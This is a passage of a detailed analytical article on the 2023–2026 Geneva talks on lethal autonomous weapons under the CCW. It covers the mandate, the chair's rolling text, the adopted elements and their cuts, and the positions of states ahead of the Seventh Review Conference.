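# The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, 2023–2026: the mandate, the rolling text and the Seventh Review Conference

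## The forum, the 2023 mandate and how the chair ran the talks

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are weapons that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator intervening. From March 2024 to September 2026, a group of government experts met in Geneva to draft text that no participating state would reject, setting out what an international instrument on these weapons might contain. They agreed on a text on 4 September 2026, and it went to a conference of 128 states in November. A majority there hoped to make it the starting point for a treaty, but the diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules, Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the conference closed on the morning of 21 November with a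 decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled. The experts have two more years to do this.

### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, called High Contracting Parties. The treaty is a framework that bans no weapon itself but to which states attach protocols, each a binding agreement on one class of weapon. There are five so far, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind by war. A state can belong to the CCW without joining every protocol. The *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) recorded 123 parties to the convention and 91 to the protocol on unexploded munitions. A protocol enters into force six months after twenty states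 have consented to be bound by it. A protocol on LAWS could therefore take effect with only twenty states, but any of the 128 parties could first block its adoption.

That is because the CCW works by consensus. The parties do not vote, and a single objection stops a proposal, whether it concerns procedure or substance. They spent almost all of the first day of their November 2023 annual meeting on the rules of procedure. They did the same a year later, according to Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. In 2025 they could hardly find anyone to preside. According to the CCW's *Final report* (2025), all three regional groups said in September that they could not name a candidate. A Ugandan diplomat came forward in October on the understanding that the meeting would be cut from three days to one, with no general debate. It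 lasted 31 minutes by Reaching Critical Will's count.

These annual meetings continue the treaty's work and set its calendar. Every five years the parties also hold a review conference, where they examine the whole treaty and consider proposals for new protocols. The Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, was therefore the natural time for a decision on LAWS.

The CCW is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, and the Geneva text relies throughout on three IHL rules. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Precautions in attack are the feasible steps a commander must take to verify the target and spare civilians, including calling off an attack that turns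 out to be unlawful. All three depend on judgements about a particular place and time. A commander who launches a weapon that will pick its own target an hour later has to make those judgements early and with less information, and much of the argument in Geneva was about how much human involvement the law then requires. The experts provisionally agreed, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), that IHL places its obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". Türkiye, however, has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which codifies the three rules, and a United Nations transcript records its delegate saying on the last day that the text could not expand Turkish obligations.

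States first took up the subject in 2013, when the annual meeting told its chair to convene informal expert discussions. These took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The Fifth Review Conference then created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties, and gave it ten days of meetings in 2017 under the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that IHL continues to apply to LAWS and that humans keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, but they did not agree on anything firmer. Campaigners hoped the Sixth Review Conference in 2021 would produce a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, the parties told the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" for another year. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity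 to regulate killer robots fails* called this an "ambiguous mandate", with some justification, since the group could fulfil it through discussion alone. *Road to nowhere* (Acheson, 2022) described the group's July 2022 report as "hollowed out", and the May 2023 report was no fuller.

### What the parties agreed in November 2023

The meeting that produced the mandate for the next three years went badly from the first morning, when Russia's objection to letting observers speak in formal session started a day-long argument. Varella and Acheson (2023), in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*, report that delegates discussed the GGE's future only behind closed doors and partly after hours, when the UN's energy-saving system had reportedly turned out the lights. The parties agreed on wording that put off several disputes. The group had to formulate a "set of elements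 of an instrument" by consensus, leaving open what kind of instrument this would be, and to finish its work "preferably before the end of 2025".

The mandate asked experts to formulate a "set of elements", which is not the same as negotiating a treaty. More than 100 states had by then called for a binding instrument, while others did not want negotiations, and both groups could accept this wording. Supporters of a treaty got an instruction to produce a text, which the 2021 mandate had lacked, while opponents were assured that the text would only be material for possible later work. For states that objected even to elements, the parties added "and other possible measures", which could mean voluntary good practice. The distinction between elements and a treaty still mattered in the final week of the talks. According to a United Nations transcript, France's delegate reminded the room on 3 September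 2026 that the text was not a treaty and that the group had no mandate to negotiate one. Portugal's delegate concluded that delegations could therefore be more flexible.

The GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) contains five positions on legal form: a binding instrument under the CCW, a non-binding one, a clarification of how existing law applies, a set of prohibitions and regulations based on IHL, and no further legal measures. The parties declined to prejudge the instrument's nature, so supporters of all five could work on the same text without changing their positions. The parties told the group to take existing protocols as an example, which pleased supporters of a treaty, and to consider "other options". On 4 September 2026 Türkiye was still insisting that the work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument. The following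 week Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol on the basis of the same text.

The words "by consensus" obscured a disagreement over whether the talks belonged in the CCW. Varella and Acheson wanted states to move to a forum where a few military powers could not block the rest, such as the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. Russia has always maintained that the CCW is the right platform and that discussion elsewhere is counterproductive. Treaty supporters who accepted consensus gave the CCW another chance and kept the option of going to the General Assembly, but in return every party gained a veto over every line of the text.

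The parties asked the GGE to report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026, and to finish a year earlier if possible. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had jointly called for a binding instrument by 2026, and governments that shared their urgency could cite the earlier deadline. Governments in less of a hurry knew that missing it would have no consequences. The group missed it, and in November 2025 the parties scheduled ten more days of talks.

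Varella and Acheson dismissed the whole formula as "heavily caveated words" meant to give an illusion of progress towards negotiations. They were largely right about legal form, which was as open a question in November 2026 as it had been three years before. But they underrated the other half of the compromise, which gave the GGE a product to deliver and several years to deliver it. Earlier groups had mostly relied on annual renewals. Much depended on whether a chair could make use of the new arrangement.

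### From state proposals to a rolling text

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador in Geneva, chaired the group throughout. He had 30 formal days, split into six one-week sessions: March and August 2024, March and September 2025, and 2–6 March and 31 August–4 September 2026.

In den Bosch used the first session to collect positions. Before the second, he and his team turned them into a draft, which he called a rolling text because he meant to keep revising it. He told the review conference's Preparatory Committee that this first version combined what states had proposed at the March session, in the months after it and in the group's earlier work, according to the machine transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. That origin probably helped, because delegations could not easily dismiss a sentence they disliked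 as the chair's invention. He said the text moved delegations from political positioning to legal, military and technological detail.

The draft had five parts, which delegates called boxes. Box I contained the characterisation, a working description of what counts as a LAWS. Box II dealt with the application of IHL, Box III with prohibitions and the human role in using the weapons, Box IV with measures across a weapon's life cycle, from design to use, and Box V with responsibility and accountability. This division let the group argue about one subject at a time and let the chair redraft that part alone, often within a day. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists new versions of Boxes I and II on 5 March 2025, of Box III on 6 March, and of Box I again on 3 September, with further suggestions on Box I the next day.

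The text opened with the reservation that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". This made it easier for delegations to agree provisionally. A delegation could accept a paragraph in March knowing that it could withdraw its agreement in September if it disliked the rest of the package. Because every delegation could do this, no sentence was settled until the last evening, however many rounds it had survived. After the annual meeting of November 2024, Stop Killer Robots had pointed out the weakness that states had no duty to adopt the final version.

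Between sessions in den Bosch circulated a summary under his own name and consulted governments singly and in groups. Observers, meaning states outside the CCW, international organisations and campaigners, had separate consultations. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, describes one of these, held online on 28 January 2026, at which the chair went through his team's latest changes. A new draft then went out and the cycle began again. The main versions, following the lists of Digital Watch, Reaching Critical Will and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, were these:

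| Date | Document | Place in the process |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 26 November 2024 | Rolling text | End of the first year |
| 12 May 2025 | Rolling text | After the March 2025 session |
| 18 December 2025 | Rolling text | Basis for the March 2026 session |
| 5 June 2026 | Rolling text, now without boxes | Last full revision before the final session |
| 7 July 2026 | Draft final report | June text placed in the report's conclusions |
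| 3 September 2026 | Revised draft final report | Fourth day of the final session |
| 4 September 2026 | Final report | Adoption by consensus |

The summer of 2026 was the busiest period. In den Bosch had warned in March that he had one chance left for a complete revision. Russia's delegate asked to see a draft report by early June so that ministries in Moscow would have time to coordinate, and the chair replied that others had made the same request. After the June text, he met the parties on 19 and 22 June and the observers on 24 June. On 11 August he circulated a paper of "additional suggestions", which he stressed was not a revision of the draft report. This let him test compromises without changing the official draft. Three more rounds of consultation followed before the delegates returned to Geneva.

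### How far the chair's authority reached

As chair, in den Bosch had considerable freedom in running the meetings. At the opening on 31 August, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he told delegations that their positions were well known, skipped general statements and limited replies to two minutes. Thirty hours of meeting time remained. He started with the paragraph on characterisation, one of the hardest, and later moved the paragraphs on human control to informal evening meetings. He could also remove text, and he cut one paragraph when some states rejected the word "shall" in it as treaty language and "should" risked weakening existing duties.

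As chair, In den Bosch could not overrule an objection, call a vote or hold anyone to a compromise from the previous spring. Even the rules of procedure were adopted on 31 August only after Russia had attached conditions about the conduct of non-governmental participants. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. On the Friday afternoon the text was still unfinished. In den Bosch read into the record how the group understood the characterisation, stopped the clock (a diplomatic device that lets a meeting overrun its deadline) and told the parties to come back at half past seven to adopt the report.

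Several delegates had feared a worse ending. In March 2026, Pakistan's representative recalled that the 2023 session had ended at one or two in the morning, with delegates asking each other what they could accept and deleting almost everything. In den Bosch replied that he would consider it a personal failure if he could report only that the group had held a good discussion.

The chair's main precaution was to keep discussion of future steps out of the talks. According to a United Nations transcript, he announced on 6 March that he did not envisage recommendations in the final report or any discussion of what should happen after September. He argued that the mandate did not call for this and that the review conference could determine the way forward. Russia agreed, adding that it would be no tragedy if the group recommended nothing. Pakistan would have preferred clear recommendations, and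 Belgium's delegate worried that without enough politics the forum might become a "debating club". In August the chair still described the group's task as "Nothing less, but also nothing more" than the mandate.

In den Bosch had good reason to be cautious. If delegates had known that a paragraph was destined for a treaty, those who opposed a treaty would have fought the paragraph. But as a result, the GGE never worked out what its text was for. In den Bosch did not present a draft with recommendations until 3 September, with a day and a half left. It recommended that the review conference endorse the elements and that it decide by consensus on the group's future work. The second recommendation left the content of a new mandate blank. The remaining CCW meetings at which states could fill it in were a three-day preparatory committee the following week and then the five-day conference itself.

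## What the text says, and what was cut to reach consensus

The elements adopted on 4 September 2026 cover the same topics as the old boxes, but they are shorter and more general than the rolling text of 18 December 2025. Much of the difference arose in the last week.

### What counts as a LAWS

The other provisions apply only to weapons that meet the characterisation. The December text of the GGE on LAWS covered any "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. A system identifies a target when it recognises an object as something it may attack, selects it when it chooses that object over another, and engages it when it uses force. A drone that steers itself to a tank its operator has picked does not meet the characterisation, because a person selected the target.

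*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the lawyer Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the wording that replaced this. The new wording describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and components "operating together" that "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

States negotiated over the verb in the description. On 31 August, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, had proposed components that operate together "to identify, select, and engage". Israel preferred this wording because it tied the components to their function. The United Kingdom, Norway, Japan and others wanted the word "can", so that a weapon able to kill would still be covered when used only to destroy equipment. The adopted wording, "is capable of", followed their position. According to a United Nations transcript,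 the chair stated for the record before the adoption that capability applies to the whole description, and that neither the purpose of a design nor its primary function matters. A missile battery whose crew normally chooses every target is therefore covered if it also has a mode in which it chooses targets itself.

Delegations found it harder to agree on lethality. The chair offered to add "with lethal force", which Israel and Greece welcomed. Belgium objected that this might exclude cyber weapons and weapons not meant to kill. Denmark pointed out that the IHL rules on weapons contain no test of lethality. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, several delegations would have accepted "with force". They ended up with a reference to loss of life in the main sentence and a separate paragraph qualifying it. In the December version, that paragraph kept a system within the characterisation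 even if a particular use only injured people or damaged objects. A system that cannot kill still seems to fall outside the characterisation, as Belgium had feared.

The group also had to decide how much a person must specify in advance for a weapon not to count as autonomous. If operators send a munition to find and strike any radar of a given type, it is a LAWS, because the munition selects which radars to attack. If they send it at a particular formation of vehicles that they have picked out themselves, it may still select which vehicle to hit first, but it falls outside the characterisation because people chose the "specific group of targets". In den Bosch's recorded understanding makes this distinction. Norway's delegate gave the example of a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a certain road, and contrasted it with three enemy combatants in different parts of the battlefield, who would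 not form such a group.

This exception is hard to reconcile with the rule that a weapon's capability decides whether it is a LAWS, since the same munition is a LAWS or not depending on its orders. The exception also sets no condition on timing. The chair's draft of 31 August would have required personnel to determine the moment of engagement as well as the target. China objected that weapons triggered passively have existed since the First World War, and that nobody can know in advance when one will go off, so the condition would cover many weapons that are not autonomous. Singapore said that a state can anticipate the circumstances of an attack but never determine them. Israel held that only the choice of target mattered. The understanding that the chair finally recorded depends on who chose the group and does not mention timing, so a munition sent after the convoy stays outside the characterisation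 even if it catches up an hour later in the middle of a village. IHL would still govern the attack, but safeguards written for LAWS would not apply.

Sari criticises the states in EJIL: Talk! for agreeing on a formula but leaving its meaning open. "Functionally integrated" covered only parts that a weapon needs to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so under that wording the station was not part of the weapon. "Operating together" is looser. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the sensor that finds the target and the launcher that fires may change from minute to minute, and nobody can say beforehand which combination is the weapon system. If every component that could contribute counts, states may have to conduct legal reviews of equipment that is not a weapon.

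In den Bosch had told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one. Sari seems right to doubt this, because Israel apparently took the new phrase to be narrower and South Africa took it to be wider. Israel welcomed the change because it eased worries about the "potentially broad scope" of functional integration. South Africa welcomed it because it covered functions carried out as part of a wider set of systems.

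### Do the prohibitions add anything to existing law?

The two-tier approach bans some autonomous weapons outright and regulates the rest. Prohibitions and regulations based on international humanitarian law were already one of the five options in the 2022 report of the Group of Governmental Experts. Spain's delegate recalled in September 2026 that many delegations, including Spain's, had wanted this structure from the start and that the others later accepted it.

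The first tier of the December text forbade the use of LAWS that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot be used lawfully. It also forbade using LAWS to attack civilians. IHL already forbids such weapons and attacks, whatever the technology, so these paragraphs at most remove any doubt that IHL covers LAWS.

A more useful prohibition banned the use of LAWS whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. Additional Protocol I already outlaws attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit, but "anticipated" puts more weight on foresight, which a commander loses when a weapon selects its own targets. A radar-hunting munition released over open sea for twenty minutes would pass this test. The same munition might fail if it searched for two days over a region where civilian airports use similar radars. In its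 *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described the paragraph as a way of putting the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice, not as new law. It listed the paragraph among the provisions that states had to retain.

They did not keep the paragraph. Brazil and the ICRC both said so the following week at the review conference's preparatory committee, according to the United Nations transcript, and Brazil's delegate complained that the final version failed to recognise an obligation derived from existing IHL. The paragraph probably survived until the last two days, since in den Bosch did not mention it when he listed his main changes on 3 September. One likely reason for cutting a rule that Brazil considered existing law is that states disagree about what the law is. The American delegate,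 whose country has never ratified Additional Protocol I, had said on 3 September that the main work left was to state legal principles accurately, given that delegations belonged to different treaties.

Türkiye, which is also outside that protocol, went further on the last afternoon. Its delegate put on record that "must" in the text reflects existing obligations and applies to each state only to the extent of its own obligations. Accepting the word did not mean accepting that the rules were settled customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined. On that reading, each state follows its own obligations on the legal review of new weapons, which Additional Protocol I requires. Türkiye's statement does not bind other states, but it weakens any later argument that the consensus of 4 September shows all 128 parties accepting these rules as law.

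The second tier covers every LAWS that the first does not ban. The December text called on states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and to ensure that they could deactivate a weapon in time or that it would disable itself. It also called on them to carry out legal reviews, test systems in realistic simulations and train the people who use them. States were to reduce bias in data and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The text used "should" for nearly all of these measures. The paragraphs on accountability were firmer. They said that responsibility could not pass to machines and that states "must" have effective ways to investigate incidents.

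Participants disagreed about how much of the second tier survived. Norway's delegate said the adopted elements included some basic measures for keeping control, attention to bias and other steps to reduce risk. Cuba listed the two-tier approach itself among the losses, while France and Spain said the report confirmed it. The report does keep the two-tier structure, but the ICRC objected that its content recalls general principles of IHL and stops short of the operational guidance that developers and users of these weapons need.

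### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment"

In the December text, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to ensure that LAWS complied with the law. The adopted phrase is "control and human judgment", so "human" now modifies only "judgment". Human Rights Watch (2026) had strongly recommended that it modify both words. A government could therefore argue that software which keeps a weapon inside a set area provides the control, as long as a person exercised judgement earlier.

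Governments that accept the phrase already read it differently. Italy's delegate spoke of control that people exercise "directly or indirectly". Russia called human control an important element in complying with IHL but wanted each state to decide on its forms and methods. Türkiye said that the wording sets no standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Even advocates of strict rules rarely ask for constant direct control, and the dispute is mainly about what a person must know and be able to do.

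Campaigners argue for "meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) called it a condition of any real accountability, and described the user's functional understanding of the system as a key part of that control. The ICRC had asked the group to keep the detailed measures under the human-control paragraph because they set out how states should apply it in practice. The ICRC also said that control would not be meaningful unless a weapon found, chose and attacked its targets predictably.

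Türkiye and the ICRC could both cite "control and human judgment" to support different requirements for the radar munition. Under Türkiye's reading, a commander could probably approve the radar type and the search area before launch and leave the rest to the weapon. The ICRC would also ask whether the area was small enough, the time short enough and the munition predictable enough for the commander to foresee what it would strike.

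The text may also have narrowed the range of law that the human role is meant to serve. Human Rights Watch had welcomed a reference to "applicable international law, in particular IHL", because it included human rights law. Brazil, Ireland and In den Bosch all said the adopted version concerns international law in armed conflict. Most lawyers think human rights law still applies in wartime, but a government that disagrees can now read the phrase as excluding it.

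### What disappeared in the last week

The paragraph on manufacture was cut first. The December version said that states "shall refrain" from making, buying, storing or passing on any LAWS that nobody could use lawfully, with a small exception for training and countermeasures. This provision reached furthest beyond the battlefield, into factories and export licences. In den Bosch removed it on 3 September because some delegations rejected "shall", while "should" risked weakening existing duties. According to the United Nations transcript, he added that the subject could return in negotiations on an instrument.

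The dilemma was real, but it may not fully explain the deletion. The group used "must" elsewhere, and Türkiye found a way to accept it. New Zealand's delegate thought the text could still keep the substance without being too prescriptive. Austria, Brazil, Belgium, Cuba, Chile and the Philippines also regretted the deletion, though the Philippines supported the chair's decision. Armenia would have liked the text to cover the transfer of autonomous weapons and their diversion to other users, and India had also raised diversion.

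Other provisions were cut with less explanation. The table lists the main ones that governments named at the preparatory committee or, in Chile's case, on 3 September.

| Provision | A draft that contained it | Who named it as lost, weakened or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review of a system after modification | December 2025 | France, Ireland, United States |
| Limits on changes to mission parameters without human approval | December 2025 | France, Norway |
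| Regard for ethical considerations | December 2025 | Cuba, Ireland, Panama |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | July 2026 | Brazil, Cuba, Ireland, Norway |
| Explainability | July 2026 | Chile, Cuba, Norway |

The first two matter because a weapon's software can change. An update can alter how the weapon recognises its targets, so a review done at purchase may no longer describe the weapon in service. A system that learns during a mission might also widen its own search. The December text dealt with both problems. The American delegate later said the group had lacked the time to agree on when and how to review modifications. Time was short in the final week, but the paragraph had been in the draft for at least eight months, under a heading that described the wording as provisionally agreed.

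The terms predictability, reliability and traceability entered the rolling text, or returned to it, in 2026. Brazil's delegate said that they had appeared in every earlier version, but the December version contains none of them. A system is predictable if it behaves as its users expect and reliable if it does so consistently. Traceability means that people can reconstruct afterwards what the system did, and explainability, a fourth term in the paragraph, means that they can find out why. Some delegations argued that these were not agreed terms in international humanitarian law and had no shared meaning. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, tried to save the paragraph on 3 September by adding clarifications. According to the United Nations transcript, Chile's delegate pointed out that afternoon that explainability no longer had the same status as the other three terms. By the next evening the group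 had dropped those three as well.

### The ban the ICRC wanted

The ICRC's main proposals never came close to adoption. It wanted a ban on LAWS designed or used to target people, and a rule restricting the targets of all other LAWS to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

The ICRC opposed autonomous weapons that target people because it found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks. The danger is to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded, sick or trying to surrender, whom IHL protects and whose status can change in seconds. The ICRC also warned that police and security forces might adopt these weapons, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and that armed groups and criminals might obtain them. The battlefield argument is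 the strongest, because a machine would have to recognise a gesture of surrender that its designers may not have foreseen. That problem is specific to autonomy, whereas proliferation is a concern with many kinds of weapon.

The restriction to objectives that are military by nature rests on a similar point about time. A bus carrying soldiers can be a lawful target in the morning and an ordinary bus by the afternoon. The risk of a wrong strike is much smaller with a tank, because its status does not change like this. The December text asked states to restrict the use of LAWS "to military objects", which the ICRC treated as an earlier form of its own rule, but the July draft dropped even this wording.

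Both proposals would have made new law, because under IHL enemy soldiers are lawful targets, and so is a bus while it serves a military purpose. The rest of the text could attract consensus largely because states could say it described their existing duties. Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for any additional prohibition or restriction on these weapons, and a single party could block the text. The ICRC was an observer and had no such power. After the session, it proposed leaving the ban on targeting people to treaty negotiations.

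### The case for calling it an advance

In den Bosch presented the elements to the preparatory committee as "a monumental result". No delegation had got the text it preferred, he said, but work on LAWS could now continue from a stronger position than ever. The American delegate named two advances. The group had agreed on a characterisation, which had "long eluded us", and had explained why complying with IHL requires control and human judgment and how the two relate.

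The characterisation is a bigger gain than the wording on the human role. Although it leaves some points unsettled, it gives states a common description to debate, and it prevents a government from exempting a weapon by saying that it was designed for something else. The wording on the human role commits states to a principle, but they still disagree about what it requires in practice.

Many of the critics accepted the outcome too. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the final report did not fully reflect the progress of the talks but gave states enough to start negotiating. In August the ICRC had called the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations. In September it used the same words for the adopted report and the work behind it taken together, although the group had by then removed provisions that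 the ICRC had described as essential. Organisations that wanted negotiations to start had good reason to find almost any agreed text sufficient, so their approval is weak evidence of its quality. The regrets of Norway, Ireland and Brazil are better evidence, because these governments also wanted negotiations and had little to gain from criticising the text on which they hoped to base them.

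## Which states want a treaty, which do not, and the pressure from New York

At the preparatory committee in September 2026, nearly all the parties that spoke welcomed the adopted text, and most said the work should stay in the CCW. They disagreed about whether to start negotiating and whether the result should be binding. Their reasons appear in the machine transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

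### Governments that want a protocol

Austria wanted a protocol for legal clarity. Without common rules, its delegate said, states would develop "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine international law. Brazil also wanted a binding protocol and ruled out a simple extension of the old mandate. New Zealand argued that a binding instrument would set common standards and provide a durable framework. Ireland stressed that armed forces were increasingly using autonomous weapons. Panama doubted that talks without a negotiating mandate were worth their cost, and suggested limiting them to five days if the parties insisted on holding them.

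Not all of these governments wanted every provision to be binding. Switzerland wanted a legally binding instrument but would accept one that combined binding rules with political commitments. Norway took a similar position and wanted the mandate to allow for practical guidelines. Peru was more cautious. It supported rules on which systems to prohibit and which to regulate, but acknowledged that the parties disagreed about legal form and asked for a mandate balanced enough to win broad support.

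### Governments that leave the legal form open

France said the new mandate could be to negotiate an instrument but, since others might disagree, it would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. Germany wanted a "meaningful instrument" and did not say whether it should be legally binding. The United Kingdom's priority was to preserve the consensus reached in September, and Japan wanted rules that took account of both humanitarian and security concerns.

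France and Germany had already said they were ready to negotiate, in a joint statement of September 2025 that the United Kingdom and Japan had not signed. Singapore gave the fullest reasons for caution. Its delegate said many would consider a binding instrument the "gold standard", but a premature one would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building and using these weapons stayed out. Singapore was open to a mandate for more detailed legal, operational and technical work first.

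### Governments that oppose new binding rules

Russia wants the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions". It sees large advantages in autonomous weapons and expects them to reduce the harm done in war. Israel stressed that the September report did not prejudge the nature of the "possible" elements. Türkiye does not want the text to become a step towards a binding instrument, as it had already told the GGE.

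The United States prefers guidelines. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate proposed more work on how existing law applies, with subgroups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The United States is also wary of treaty supporters' vocabulary. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that in March the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

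India asked for enough time to continue deliberations, though it did not reject an instrument outright. Austria and Brazil had a different next step in mind. India also warned against stigmatising new technologies or impeding legitimate research, and said that states "inhabit different security realities". All five of these states build military drones, so binding limits would restrict them more than they would restrict Panama.

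### China's position

In a brief statement to the preparatory committee, China welcomed the report, supported the "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention" and said it hoped for a mutually acceptable mandate. The statement commits China to the CCW and to some further development of rules, but not to a binding instrument or a date.

In 2018 China told the GGE that it wanted a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development. Its definition required, among other things, that nobody could switch the weapons off once launched, and was so narrow that the ban would have covered few weapons any army would want. China was not among the states that declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate. But unlike Russia, it did not tell the preparatory committee that new rules were unnecessary, so it could accept almost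 any mandate the others agreed on.

### Is existing law enough?

Nobody in these talks disputes that IHL applies to autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel argue that it is sufficient, according to *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). The ICRC says IHL does not sufficiently address the specific risks of these weapons.

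The American delegate gave the ICRC some support in September by saying that the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to LAWS. If the United States, with its many military lawyers, has not settled that question, smaller armed forces are unlikely to settle it by reading the Geneva Conventions. But guidelines could also answer it, perhaps sooner than a treaty if the United States helped to write them. The case for a treaty therefore also depends on showing that states should forbid some things that are lawful now, such as autonomous attacks on enemy soldiers, and that armed forces would not reliably follow guidelines.

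The argument about control is partly about wording. Some delegations objected to the term "human control" because it does not appear in IHL. Pakistan's delegate replied that the test should be whether the safeguards meet the challenges of this century. Pakistan had the better argument, because the people who wrote the rules of distinction and proportionality assumed that a person would choose the target, so they had no reason to require that.

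Accountability is harder. If a munition searching for military radars destroys one at a civilian airport, the state that launched it remains responsible, with or without a new treaty. But to convict the commander of a war crime, a prosecutor would generally have to prove intent or knowledge, and the commander may have known only the type of target and the search area. Binding limits on area and duration would give a court a standard for judging the commander's decision, but the adopted elements do not provide one.

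Austria feared that states would interpret the text differently, and Italy, Russia and Türkiye already describe the required human role in different ways. A treaty would reduce this divergence only if it were more specific than the September text, since states could easily write the same ambiguous phrase into a protocol.

The claim that autonomy could spare civilians is plausible for some weapons, and the UN General Assembly has acknowledged that new technologies could help to protect civilians "in certain circumstances". Russia's delegate offered no evidence for the claim in September. It is also a better argument against a total ban than against the two-tier approach, which would let states keep many of the weapons that protect civilians.

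ICRC (2026) argues for acting early, because the risks will be harder to contain once armed forces have deployed these weapons widely. It cites the CCW protocol that banned blinding lasers before they were widely used. The precedent is encouraging but not very close, since few armed forces had built their plans around blinding lasers. By contrast, In den Bosch told diplomats in New York in 2025 that many states, "if not all", were deeply interested in capabilities that AI and LAWS promise.

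### Who counted the supporters, and what they counted

Treaty supporters can cite three rising figures, which measure two different things. The number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 in March 2026. The November 2026 figure of 98 is the number of states in favour of a binding instrument.

Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists 42 states, of which 39 are parties to the CCW and three, Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand, are observers. In it, they called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations of an instrument" but did not ask for the instrument to be binding, which probably made it easier for France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan to sign.

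Most of the later figures come from Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Automated Decision Research is a monitoring project that works with Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. It counted 46 supporting states by the end of 2025, from the joint statement and a working paper based on it. Another 26 declared their support at the March 2026 session, where the African Group of CCW parties made a statement. Four more joined in September by signing an updated version of Brazil's statement, which then had 47 signatories.

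| Date | Who counted | States | What they supported | CCW parties among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Brazil and the other signatories | 42 | Negotiations on the text | 39 |
| March 2026 | Automated Decision Research | Over 70 | Negotiations on the text | 66, as given in August |
| September 2026 | Automated Decision Research | 76 | Negotiations on the text | 70 |
| September 2026 | Automated Decision Research | 130 | A binding instrument, at any time since monitoring began | – |
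| November 2026 | Stop Killer Robots | 98 | A binding instrument | – |

The figure of 66 parties comes from Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026).

Seventy of the CCW's 128 parties, a majority, have endorsed the text, but they endorsed versions from between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, before the cuts of the final week. Brazil, Ireland and Norway have since said that the shorter text is still a good enough starting point, but not all 70 have. Support was also lower among the 26 countries that spoke most often in March 2026, of which 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had taken no position.

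The figure in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* dates from the middle of the review conference and is not comparable with this series. The campaign had counted 130 states in favour of a binding instrument in August, so it must have used a narrower test in November, perhaps including only CCW parties or only recent statements. The November figure therefore does not show that 22 more states had become ready to negotiate since September, or that 32 had withdrawn their support for a treaty.

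### Three resolutions and a fourth vote

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no state can veto a resolution on LAWS. The more than sixty UN members that have not joined the CCW can also take part. The Assembly's resolutions are not binding, but the votes show how few governments are prepared to vote against further work.

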